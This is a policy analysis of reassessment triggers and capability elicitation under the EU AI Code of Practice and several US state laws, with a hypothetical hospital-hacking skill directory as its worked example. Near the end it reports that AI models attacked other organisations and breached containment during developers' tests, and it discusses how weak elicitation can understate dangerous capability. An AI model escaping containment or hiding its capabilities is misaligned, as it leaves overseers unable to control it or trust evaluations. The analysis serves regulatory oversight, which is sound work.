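Even if nothing has triggered an update, a signatory must send the AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months for each of its most capable models on the market. This update also requires a full assessment. Older models have no six-month deadline, even if they are widely used, but a material change can still trigger an update.

The signatory can skip the six-month update in any of three situations:

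- The model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report.
- The signatory will release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for every risk that the signatory has identified.

The exception for unchanged models is narrow because Samwald and colleagues leave out the word "materially", so a new tool that is too minor to trigger an update by itself can still rule the exception out. The exception for an imminent successor is looser because the Code does not specify what happens if the successor is late.

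The same comparison with a reference model can excuse a signatory from outside testing. Appendix 2.2 also requires the signatory to leave a wide enough safety margin for its uncertainty. If the model passes, the signatory no longer has to meet the six-month deadline or give outside evaluators access for monitoring, but it must still reassess after a material change.

A reference model can also lose its status, for example because a new skill has made it much better at breaking into networks. Any signatory that relied on it then has six months to find another reference model or complete the work it had skipped. That is a long time if the skill works equally well on the signatory's own model, although the skill might also be grounds for an earlier update.

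### "Substantially modified" in the state laws

The California Legislature left the phrase "substantially modified" undefined and required each large developer to describe in its framework how it determines when a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report. AGORA reproduces the definitions that California's Department of Technology must review every year, and the phrase is not among them.

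It is doubtful that adding a tool counts as modifying a model under this law. The act defines a frontier model by its training and counts compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications" as training compute, which suggests that a modification changes the weights. Its definition of deployment also distinguishes modifying a model from combining it with other software. But the act's purpose is transparency, and gaining the ability to run code may change an assistant more than slightly retraining its weights would. A company can settle the question for itself by expressly including tools in its framework.

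The second row below gives Anthropic's 2024 trigger for a full assessment, which shows one way a company could define the changes that call for a new assessment. Anthropic wrote it before SB 53 and for a different purpose. The other definitions in the table are hypothetical.

| Possible definition of a substantial modification | Would a skill directory, added three months after release, need a new report? |
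|---|---|
| Any retraining that changes the weights | No |
| Fourfold effective compute, or six months of accumulated enhancements | Not yet |
| A rise of 10 points on the developer's own dangerous tasks | Only if the testers try a skill that helps enough |
| Any new kind of tool | Yes, by the day it opens |

All four definitions seem compatible with SB 53. A developer that ignored its own definition could face a penalty, but it can change the definition and has 30 days to publish a material change with its reasons. It could therefore narrow the definition, open the directory the next day and tell the public three weeks later. Until then, the ban on misleading statements would limit what it could claim.

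Frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less don't have to publish a framework, so the public may never learn how they interpret the phrase. Their interpretation matters less, because their transparency reports don't have to include risk assessments.

New York uses the same wording as California. Cooley describes New York's framework requirements as copied from California's, so in New York, too, the developer defines the phrase first. But New York has a clearer route to an official definition, because its new office in the Department of Financial Services could use its rule-making power to specify that the phrase covers a new kind of tool.

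Illinois does not define "substantial" either, as the law firm Crowell & Moring points out. In the enrolled text from the Illinois General Assembly, the duty to publish a framework begins in 2028, but the clause on transparency reports has no separate start date. This suggests that in 2027 developers will have to report substantial modifications in Illinois, although state law will not yet require them to explain what they count as substantial. However, Davis Wright Tremaine lists the reports after the 2028 date, so lawyers may read the timing differently. In practice, most large developers will already have a definition for California.

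The Illinois audit also checks how the company applies its own definition of a substantial modification. If the company's framework counts any new kind of tool as one, and the company opens a skill directory without a new report, the auditor should report a material deviation. If the framework counts only retraining, the auditor has no deviation to report.

### A skill directory, step by step

Suppose a large developer releases a model with a browser and a code runner on 1 March 2028, when all these rules will apply. The model succeeds in 35 per cent of simulated hospital break-ins, and the developer considers 50 per cent unacceptable. On 1 June the developer opens a directory from which the model can install skills written by third parties. On 1 July an outsider publishes a skill there that raises the success rate to 60 per cent.

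| Date | The Code | California | New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March: release | The developer completes a full assessment, with the browser and code runner, before release. It sends the Model Report to the AI Office by release. | The developer publishes a transparency report by release, with summaries of its risk assessments. | The same. Illinois also requires the summaries in machine-readable form. |
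| 1 June: directory | If the change is material, the developer completes a full assessment and updates its report before the directory opens. | The developer publishes a new report by the opening, if its framework counts the directory as a substantial modification. | The same, unless New York's office has set its own definition. In Illinois, the auditor later checks the decision. |
| 1 July: skill | The developer reassesses the model within a "reasonable" time of learning about the skill, and restricts or withdraws the model if the risk is unacceptable. | Probably no new report, because the developer has released nothing new. | The same. |

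In March, the main uncertainty under the Code is whether the developer was already considering the directory. If it was, the directory is part of the expected use context and belongs in the first assessment. The state laws don't require testing even with the browser, so what the developer has to do depends on its own framework.

By June, the case for a new assessment under the Code is strong. The developer has chosen to open a directory that gives the model access to a large and growing set of tools. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of adequate testing time, and to allow that long, testers would have to start in early May. They can test only existing skills, so they would need to choose some that are likely to help an attacker and leave a margin for skills published later.

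The Code's examples include affordances that "will change", so the developer would have only a weak argument that an empty directory adds no tools. The case is harder if the developer adds one harmless-looking skill a day. A hundred skills together could be material even if no single one is, and Measure 7.6 has no rule for adding up small changes.

The July skill is the most difficult part of the case. An outsider wrote it, but the developer may have approved it for the directory. If approval is a deliberate change to the model, the developer would have to complete a full assessment before approving any skill that makes a material difference. If the directory accepts skills automatically, the developer could argue that it changed nothing and only has to act within a reasonable time. A company that checks skills carefully would then face the stricter deadline, which would perversely reward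 not checking. The Code requires signatories to interpret each measure in light of its purpose, which counts against that result, but the text does not rule it out.

The Code doesn't specify how long a "reasonable" time is. Four weeks would match the example for testing, but that is much too long to leave available a skill that takes the model past the developer's own limit. Measure 4.2 lets a signatory continue to offer a model only if its risks are acceptable, so the sensible response would be to remove the skill on the day the developer confirms the result and complete the assessment afterwards.

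Removing the skill may not be enough, since anyone who has downloaded it can still use it in another scaffold. The developer could also block requests that match the skill's instructions, limit the model's access to command lines, or withdraw the model. If the developer has published the weights, it can do little except warn people.

The developer also has to find out about the skill. It runs the directory as part of its own product, so it must monitor the model there, and it would struggle to explain why it missed a popular hacking skill for two months. If the outsider had published the skill on an obscure forum instead, the developer might reasonably not have known about it.

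California law does not clearly require the developer to publish anything in July. The developer's March report may state that the model was below its threshold for cyberattacks, and that statement was reasonable at the time. SB 53 does not expressly require the developer to correct the report. But repeating the claim after learning about the skill would be risky, because the developer could no longer easily call it reasonable.

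If the criminal group then used the skill to lock a real hospital's records, the Code would require the developer to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning of its model's involvement, or within two days if the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. California requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days and Illinois within 72 hours, and both require disclosure within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But an attack that injured a dozen patients would probably not meet either state's threshold for catastrophic harm, so it would not be a critical safety incident unless the model had also escaped human control.

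### Events or a calendar

Event-based triggers focus testing on the changes most likely to matter. With only a six-month schedule, the developer in this example would next have to test on 1 September, three months after its directory opened and two months after the dangerous skill became available. Shorter intervals reduce the delay but require more assessments. If a change comes at a random time, the average wait for the next test is three months on a six-month schedule and six weeks on a quarterly one. Frequent full assessments can also become hurried, as Anthropic found with its old three-month schedule.

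An event trigger is weak because it depends on someone noticing the event and deciding that it is large enough to require a new assessment. That person usually works for the developer, which saves time and money if the answer is no. Small improvements can also add up. If a developer treats any change below 5 points as immaterial, and its scaffold improves by 2 points a month, no single change triggers a test, but after six months the score has risen by 12 points, more than a 10-point safety margin. Reassessing on a fixed date catches this, and a regulator can check that it was done without arguing about what "material" means.

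The Code requires assessments both on a fixed schedule and after certain changes, which is better than either alone. However, the scheduled assessments leave out older models that may still be in wide use. The exception for unchanged models also raises a question about outsiders' skill in using them. A developer might claim that its model has the same capabilities as before because only the software around it has improved. Accepting that claim would defeat much of the purpose of a regular check, and the AI Office could usefully rule it out in guidance.

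A cheap monthly test could trigger most full assessments, and the Code already allows this through its trigger points. The developer could run the same hospital tasks each month with the best public skills it can find. At a success rate near 35 per cent, 100 runs a month could reliably detect a rise of about 13 percentage points, and 400 runs could detect a rise of about 7. Either would catch the July skill, but neither would catch a single improvement of 2 points. To detect small improvements that add up, the developer should compare each result with the score at release as well as with last month's. At the roughly $10 per attempt that UK AISI paid for long cyber runs, 400 runs would cost about $4,000, which a large developer can easily afford.

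The state laws set no fixed date for retesting a model on sale. But in California and Illinois, large developers must normally submit summaries of the risks from internal use every three months, so a company may have to report more often on the agents its own staff use than on the ones it sells.

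## Whether open wording produces adequate testing

Under the Code, the developer is the first to judge whether its elicitation was state of the art, whether its safety margin was appropriate, and whether a new tool was material. The state laws leave even more to the developer's judgment. Supporters of open wording argue that detailed test rules become outdated quickly and encourage box-ticking. Critics reply that words like "appropriate" let each company judge its own testing.

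### The case for open wording and its critics

Suppose the Code had required a budget of 2.5 million tokens per attempt in cyber tests, as used in one of the published tests described earlier. UK AISI's results with larger budgets suggest that a developer that followed this rule exactly would have reported a score that was much too low. An official who suspected this could not have cited a breach of the rule.

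The drafters also left room to add rules later. In the principles accompanying the third draft, which the European Commission published in March 2025, they wrote that specific models, such as certain models used in agentic systems, might need an additional set of measures as technology evolves. The final Code has no such set, and one written in 2025 would have described that year's scaffolds.

Some outside readers also liked the flexibility. In *Feedback on version 3, GPAI Code of Practice*, Bryson (2025) called the draft's commitment on risk analysis "very good", especially its wording on "varying degrees of depth". Under that commitment, a developer would study a serious risk more intensively than a slight one. Requiring a fixed number of attempts for every model would not achieve this. But a developer that cuts a test short can also claim that the depth was appropriate.

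CSET points out that providers decide for themselves what level of risk is acceptable, and warns that commercial interests could make them less cautious. It thinks the duty to define risk tiers in advance offers some protection, since a company then can't easily move its limit to suit a result. But this does little against weak elicitation, because a company can leave its limit at success in 50 per cent of simulated hospital break-ins and test the model just weakly enough that it succeeds in only 35 per cent.

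In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) is more concerned with company decisions that a technical report may never mention, such as what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. She argues that these decisions shape a model's safety profile, yet providers are neither accountable for them nor required to disclose them as decisions.

Signatories of the Code must explain their elicitation to the AI Office and keep records of why they chose a method. But a developer could describe its scaffold and budget in full without disclosing that it stopped testing to meet a launch date. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy of such choices, which would make them visible without requiring companies to choose in a particular way. For the hospital test, a developer might have to state why it stopped.

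Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, wants evaluation duties specified clearly enough that a regulator in one country can interpret results from an evaluator in another. That would require common definitions of an attempt, a budget and a success, but not a common number of attempts, so his aim is compatible with the drafters' wish to let methods improve.

The two sides are therefore closer than they appear. A regulator can prescribe what a developer must report and still leave the choice of test open. Their disagreement over whether anyone outside the company can tell a good test from a weak one is harder to resolve.

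### From the third draft to the final Code

The drafters received 354 submissions on the first draft and 336 on the second. They then revised several rules on when and how deeply a developer must test, sometimes making them stricter and sometimes looser.

| Subject | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests during development | At milestones that the developer defines before training starts, for example every two- to four-fold increase in effective compute, or before the model gets internet access | At trigger points that the developer justifies in its framework; examples now include time and test-time compute |
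| How far to look ahead during development | To the next milestone | Whether the risk will "soon" be unacceptable |
| Regular reassessment | Flexible triggers, with no fixed cycle | Every six months for the most capable models on the market, with three exceptions |
| Relief for models similar to a safe one | Only for a model derived directly from one that has completed the Code's process | For any model "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which can qualify by its release date |
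| Scale of risk tiers | Each developer defines its own | Each developer defines its own |

The second draft of the Code contained a fixed six-month cycle of re-evaluation. In the third draft, the drafters removed it "to ensure the Code does not create unnecessary work", according to the notes in the European Commission's text. The final version again included a six-month rule. The main objection to detailed rules doesn't apply to a fixed schedule, because a schedule doesn't prescribe a method.

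The final wording is better for agents in one respect, because it mentions test-time compute. But the draft's milestones had a practical advantage because they gave the forecast a definite end, whereas the final wording's "soon" does not. At each milestone, the developer had to ask whether the model might reach a risk tier without adequate safeguards before the next one.

No model had yet completed the Code's process when it came out, so the draft's exception for similar models would have been useless at first. Allowing older models to qualify by date solved that problem but weakened the comparison, since those models' capabilities may never have been fully elicited.

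The last row does not show an earlier change. The second draft required companies to define their tiers on a "fixed and comparable scale", but the drafters removed this requirement because it contradicted the flexibility they wanted to give signatories. For a regulator, this may be the most serious loss. One company might consider the risk unacceptable when its model succeeds in half of the simulated hospital break-ins. Another might adopt a tier like one the drafters gave as an illustration, whose content they did not endorse, in which a model completely automates cyberattacks at the scale of a well-resourced state. A model that regularly broke into hospitals could still fall well below that tier. Both companies could then report acceptable risk, and the AI Office would learn very little from their reports about which model was more dangerous.

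### What eight developers disclosed

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared eight developers' public reports with the Code's elicitation standard. The models in those reports are now more than a year old, and most of the companies have since released much stronger ones. The comparison also describes what developers chose to publish before the Commission had enforcement powers and could compel them to explain more.

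| Developer and model | Scaffold | Tools | Attempts and budget | Versions without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Resets and automatic summaries in a cyber benchmark; agent scaffolds in weapons tests | Code editor and terminal in cyber tests; unspecified tools in weapons tests | Up to five attempts in a virology test; flexible token limits in cyber tests | Helpful-only versions in weapons tests |
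| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Used where relevant, but the report does not specify in which tests | Used in cyber tests | Up to 12 attempts in cyber tests; several runs in AI research tests | Helpful-only versions, but the report does not specify in which tests |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Used in tests of cyber skills, AI research and deception | Used in cyber tests | 10 to 50 attempts in cyber tests; 50 retries in deception tests; timed runs in AI research tests | None listed |
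| Meta, Llama 4; xAI, Grok-4; DeepSeek, R1; Z.ai, GLM-4.6; Alibaba Cloud, Qwen3-Max | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Three developers had clearly adjusted more than the prompt. Anthropic's testers, for example, studied the model's failures in weapons tests and then rewrote their instructions to address them. Google DeepMind reported two ways of spending time on AI research tasks, 43 runs of 45 minutes and 16 runs of two hours, each totalling about 32 hours. Reporting how the time was divided is much more useful to a reader than stating only that the model had "sufficient" time.

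Even these reports leave gaps. OpenAI's report shows that its testers used a helpful-only version somewhere, but not whether they used it for a particular low score. The comparison also lists none of the eight developers as adjusting rate limits, although the Code gives this as an example of elicitation. It does not cover the access or time that outside evaluators received.

The numbers of attempts are also hard to compare. If a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving a task and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 65 per cent with ten attempts, 72 per cent with twelve and over 99 per cent with fifty. Testing within Google DeepMind's range could therefore miss about a third of such tasks or almost none. A reader would need to know the number of attempts for each test, and the rule for combining them, before comparing Google DeepMind's scores with OpenAI's.

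For the other five developers, "not mentioned" means only that the Institute found nothing in their public reports. Their testers may have done extensive elicitation without reporting it, or none at all. Of the five, xAI has since become subject to the Code's standard as a signatory of this chapter, while Meta has not signed.

When the Code appeared, CSET cited another review, which similarly found that fewer than half of the firms it covered reported substantive testing for capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism, and that even those tests seemed to lack validity. The two reviews probably cover many of the same companies, so they are weaker evidence than two separate samples would be. They do suggest that disclosure varied widely when companies were free to choose. CSET considered the Code's measures much more rigorous than the best practice of the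 time.

### Why a report cannot show how well a model was elicited

Suppose two developers publish identical entries for the hospital scenario. Both gave their models a command line, a network scanner, 20 attempts and 10 million tokens per attempt, and both measured a success rate of 10 per cent. One developer's scaffold cut off every error message after the first line. That developer's model could have reached 40 per cent with a working scaffold, but nothing in the entry shows this. Starace's comparison of scaffolds showed that such faults occur in practice.

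Judging elicitation requires comparing the measured score with what a capable user could get from the same model. A report gives the measured score, but what a capable user could get is unknown, and the developer's description of its effort is only indirect evidence about it. The length of that description may reflect how careful the team was, but it may also reflect an unusual willingness to publish or lawyers' concerns about giving attackers instructions.

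A second team that tries to beat the developer's score provides better evidence. If the developer measured 35 per cent in 100 runs and an outside team reached 55 per cent in another 100 with the same model and a comparable budget, the developer very probably under-elicited the model, since chance alone would seldom produce a gap of more than about 14 points. A matching score of 35 per cent would be less informative and wouldn't prove that the developer's test found everything, because the outside team might have missed the same capabilities, especially if it started from the developer's scaffold.

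The published reports therefore can't settle whether open wording produces adequate testing. Critics can fairly say that several companies gave the public no means of judging their elicitation, but the missing information doesn't show that the tests were weak. Supporters can point to three developers that used scaffolds, tools and repeated attempts before the Commission could penalise anyone, though whether that effort was enough remains unknown. Someone outside the company would need access to the model to find out.

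### What the Commission has asked for

Until recently the Commission did not have that access. In May 2026 it still relied on developers to volunteer it, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI had offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had not produced an agreement. The UK's institute had already tested Mythos directly, although it has no power to require developers to provide a model.

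The Commission's new powers took effect on 2 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission used them on 29 August to send two sets of requests, one on safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release, and the other on copyright and training data. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests were the EU's first step to enforce the Act.

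Sources differ on how many companies received them. Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen said about ten for safety and about twenty for copyright, in an interview reported in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Mondaq gives more than 30 for copyright alone. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) gives more than 30 in all, which is closer to Virkkunen's figures.

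When the Commission requests information under Article 91, it must state its legal basis and purpose, specify what information it wants, and set a deadline. A company risks a fine if its answer is incorrect, incomplete or misleading. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. California's Attorney General has narrower grounds for challenging a weak test, because he would first have to show that the developer broke a promise in its framework or made a misleading statement about risk.

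None of this is a finding that a company tested too weakly. Boursorama describes the requests as a step before any formal investigation, and cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* names OpenAI and Anthropic among the recipients. Receiving a request does not show that a company did anything wrong. Virkkunen has warned that competition may lead companies to release products they have not tested enough, but her warning is about the market in general. The established fact is that both companies have acknowledged that their models attacked other organisations during tests.

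Those incidents also shaped further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts appointed in June 2026, contributed to these requests after a special meeting on 9 October. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to report every case in which a model breached containment, whether it affected the EU, and what they had since changed in their risk assessments and safety practices.

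These questions are about whether the companies kept their models under control during tests, not whether the tests were strong enough. A developer could do well on one and badly on the other. An agent that escapes during a difficult cyber task may have had the generous tools and large budget that the Code's elicitation standard encourages. If regulators punish only escapes, developers will have a reason to test with weaker tools. The AI Office could avoid this by asking in the same request what the tests found and how the company kept the tests contained.

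### Guidance on the open terms

The AI Office has also begun to explain parts of the Code, which may matter more to testers than the requests do. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that, at the July 2026 meeting of the Signatory Taskforce, the AI Office told signatories they can rely on marginal-risk clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence. Under such a clause, a developer accepts a risk because its model adds little to the existing danger. The AI Office thus narrowed an open term without amending the Code and before it had fined anyone.

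A longer example, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), came out in October. It interprets the commitment on who inside a company must manage risk, based on the wording, the surrounding law and the purpose. It then compares the result with good practice in other safety-critical industries and ends with priorities and a detailed checklist. The same method would suit elicitation well. A checklist for Appendix 3.2 could cover whether testers read the records of failed runs, whether scores were still rising at the largest budget, and which public scaffolds testers tried. The AI Office could replace the checklist every year, which would address much of the worry that detail will go out of date.

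The AI Office has made the most progress on who should do the testing. At a July 2026 workshop with experts from 19 organisations, it proposed a system for scoring outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports positive feedback and some concerns, and notes that the AI Office may change its views as the field develops. Virkkunen said in the TVN24 interview that the safety requests were sent with guidelines on how companies should arrange external evaluations. She justified this by the expertise and time that advanced models now require.

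Even well-qualified evaluators need enough access and time. A score for an evaluator's independence should therefore come with a record of the access and time the evaluator received. Otherwise, companies can cite the score alone.

The Commission also plans to test models itself. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing a report by the German technology site Heise, says that the Commission is building secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely only on providers' accounts. With a simulated hospital network and its own scaffold, the AI Office could attempt retests of the kind that expose under-elicitation. Like developers, it would then have to contain the models it tests.

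In the statement they published with the final Code, in the European Commission's safety chapter, the drafters called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff and for a separate team to follow developments at the frontier. They wrote that staff faced constant urgent deadlines and that no one was assigned to follow the frontier. Staffing is central to the dispute because "state of the art" is a demanding standard only if the regulator knows what the state of the art is. If only the developers know, they set the standard in practice, however the glossary defines the term.

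How well open wording works also depends on the number of companies, because an official has to read each report closely and argue about it. The drafters assumed that 5 to 15 providers would fall under these duties, but warned that the threshold of 10²⁵ operations might soon capture hundreds of models. Close reading is realistic with ten companies, but with hundreds of models the AI Office would probably need simpler rules that it can check quickly, even if they are less accurate.

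A European technical standard could eventually supply some of those rules. The drafters described the Code as a possible bridge to a harmonised standard, and Christoph addresses his recommendations partly to CEN-CENELEC, the European standards organisations. A standard would carry the presumption of conformity that the Code lacks, so a developer that met a low minimum for tools or attempts would have a much better legal defence than it has now. A weak standard would therefore do more harm than a weak guideline, and definitions and reporting formats seem safer subjects for a first standard than minimum budgets. NIST's unfinished drafts on testing could help with the definitions.

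A workshop in January 2027 on *embedded evaluation* is the next opportunity to settle some of these questions. In this kind of evaluation, independent evaluators get access to a company's models, systems, staff and documents for an extended period, much as an employee would. They could learn why the testers stopped, read the failed runs, and try a better scaffold on the same model. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks how long the access should last, who resolves disputes about its scope, and on what grounds a company may redact or delay the results. If the company can end the evaluation early or keep the evaluator from publishing what access the company refused, outside readers of the final report will again be unable to tell whether the testing elicited the model's capabilities well.
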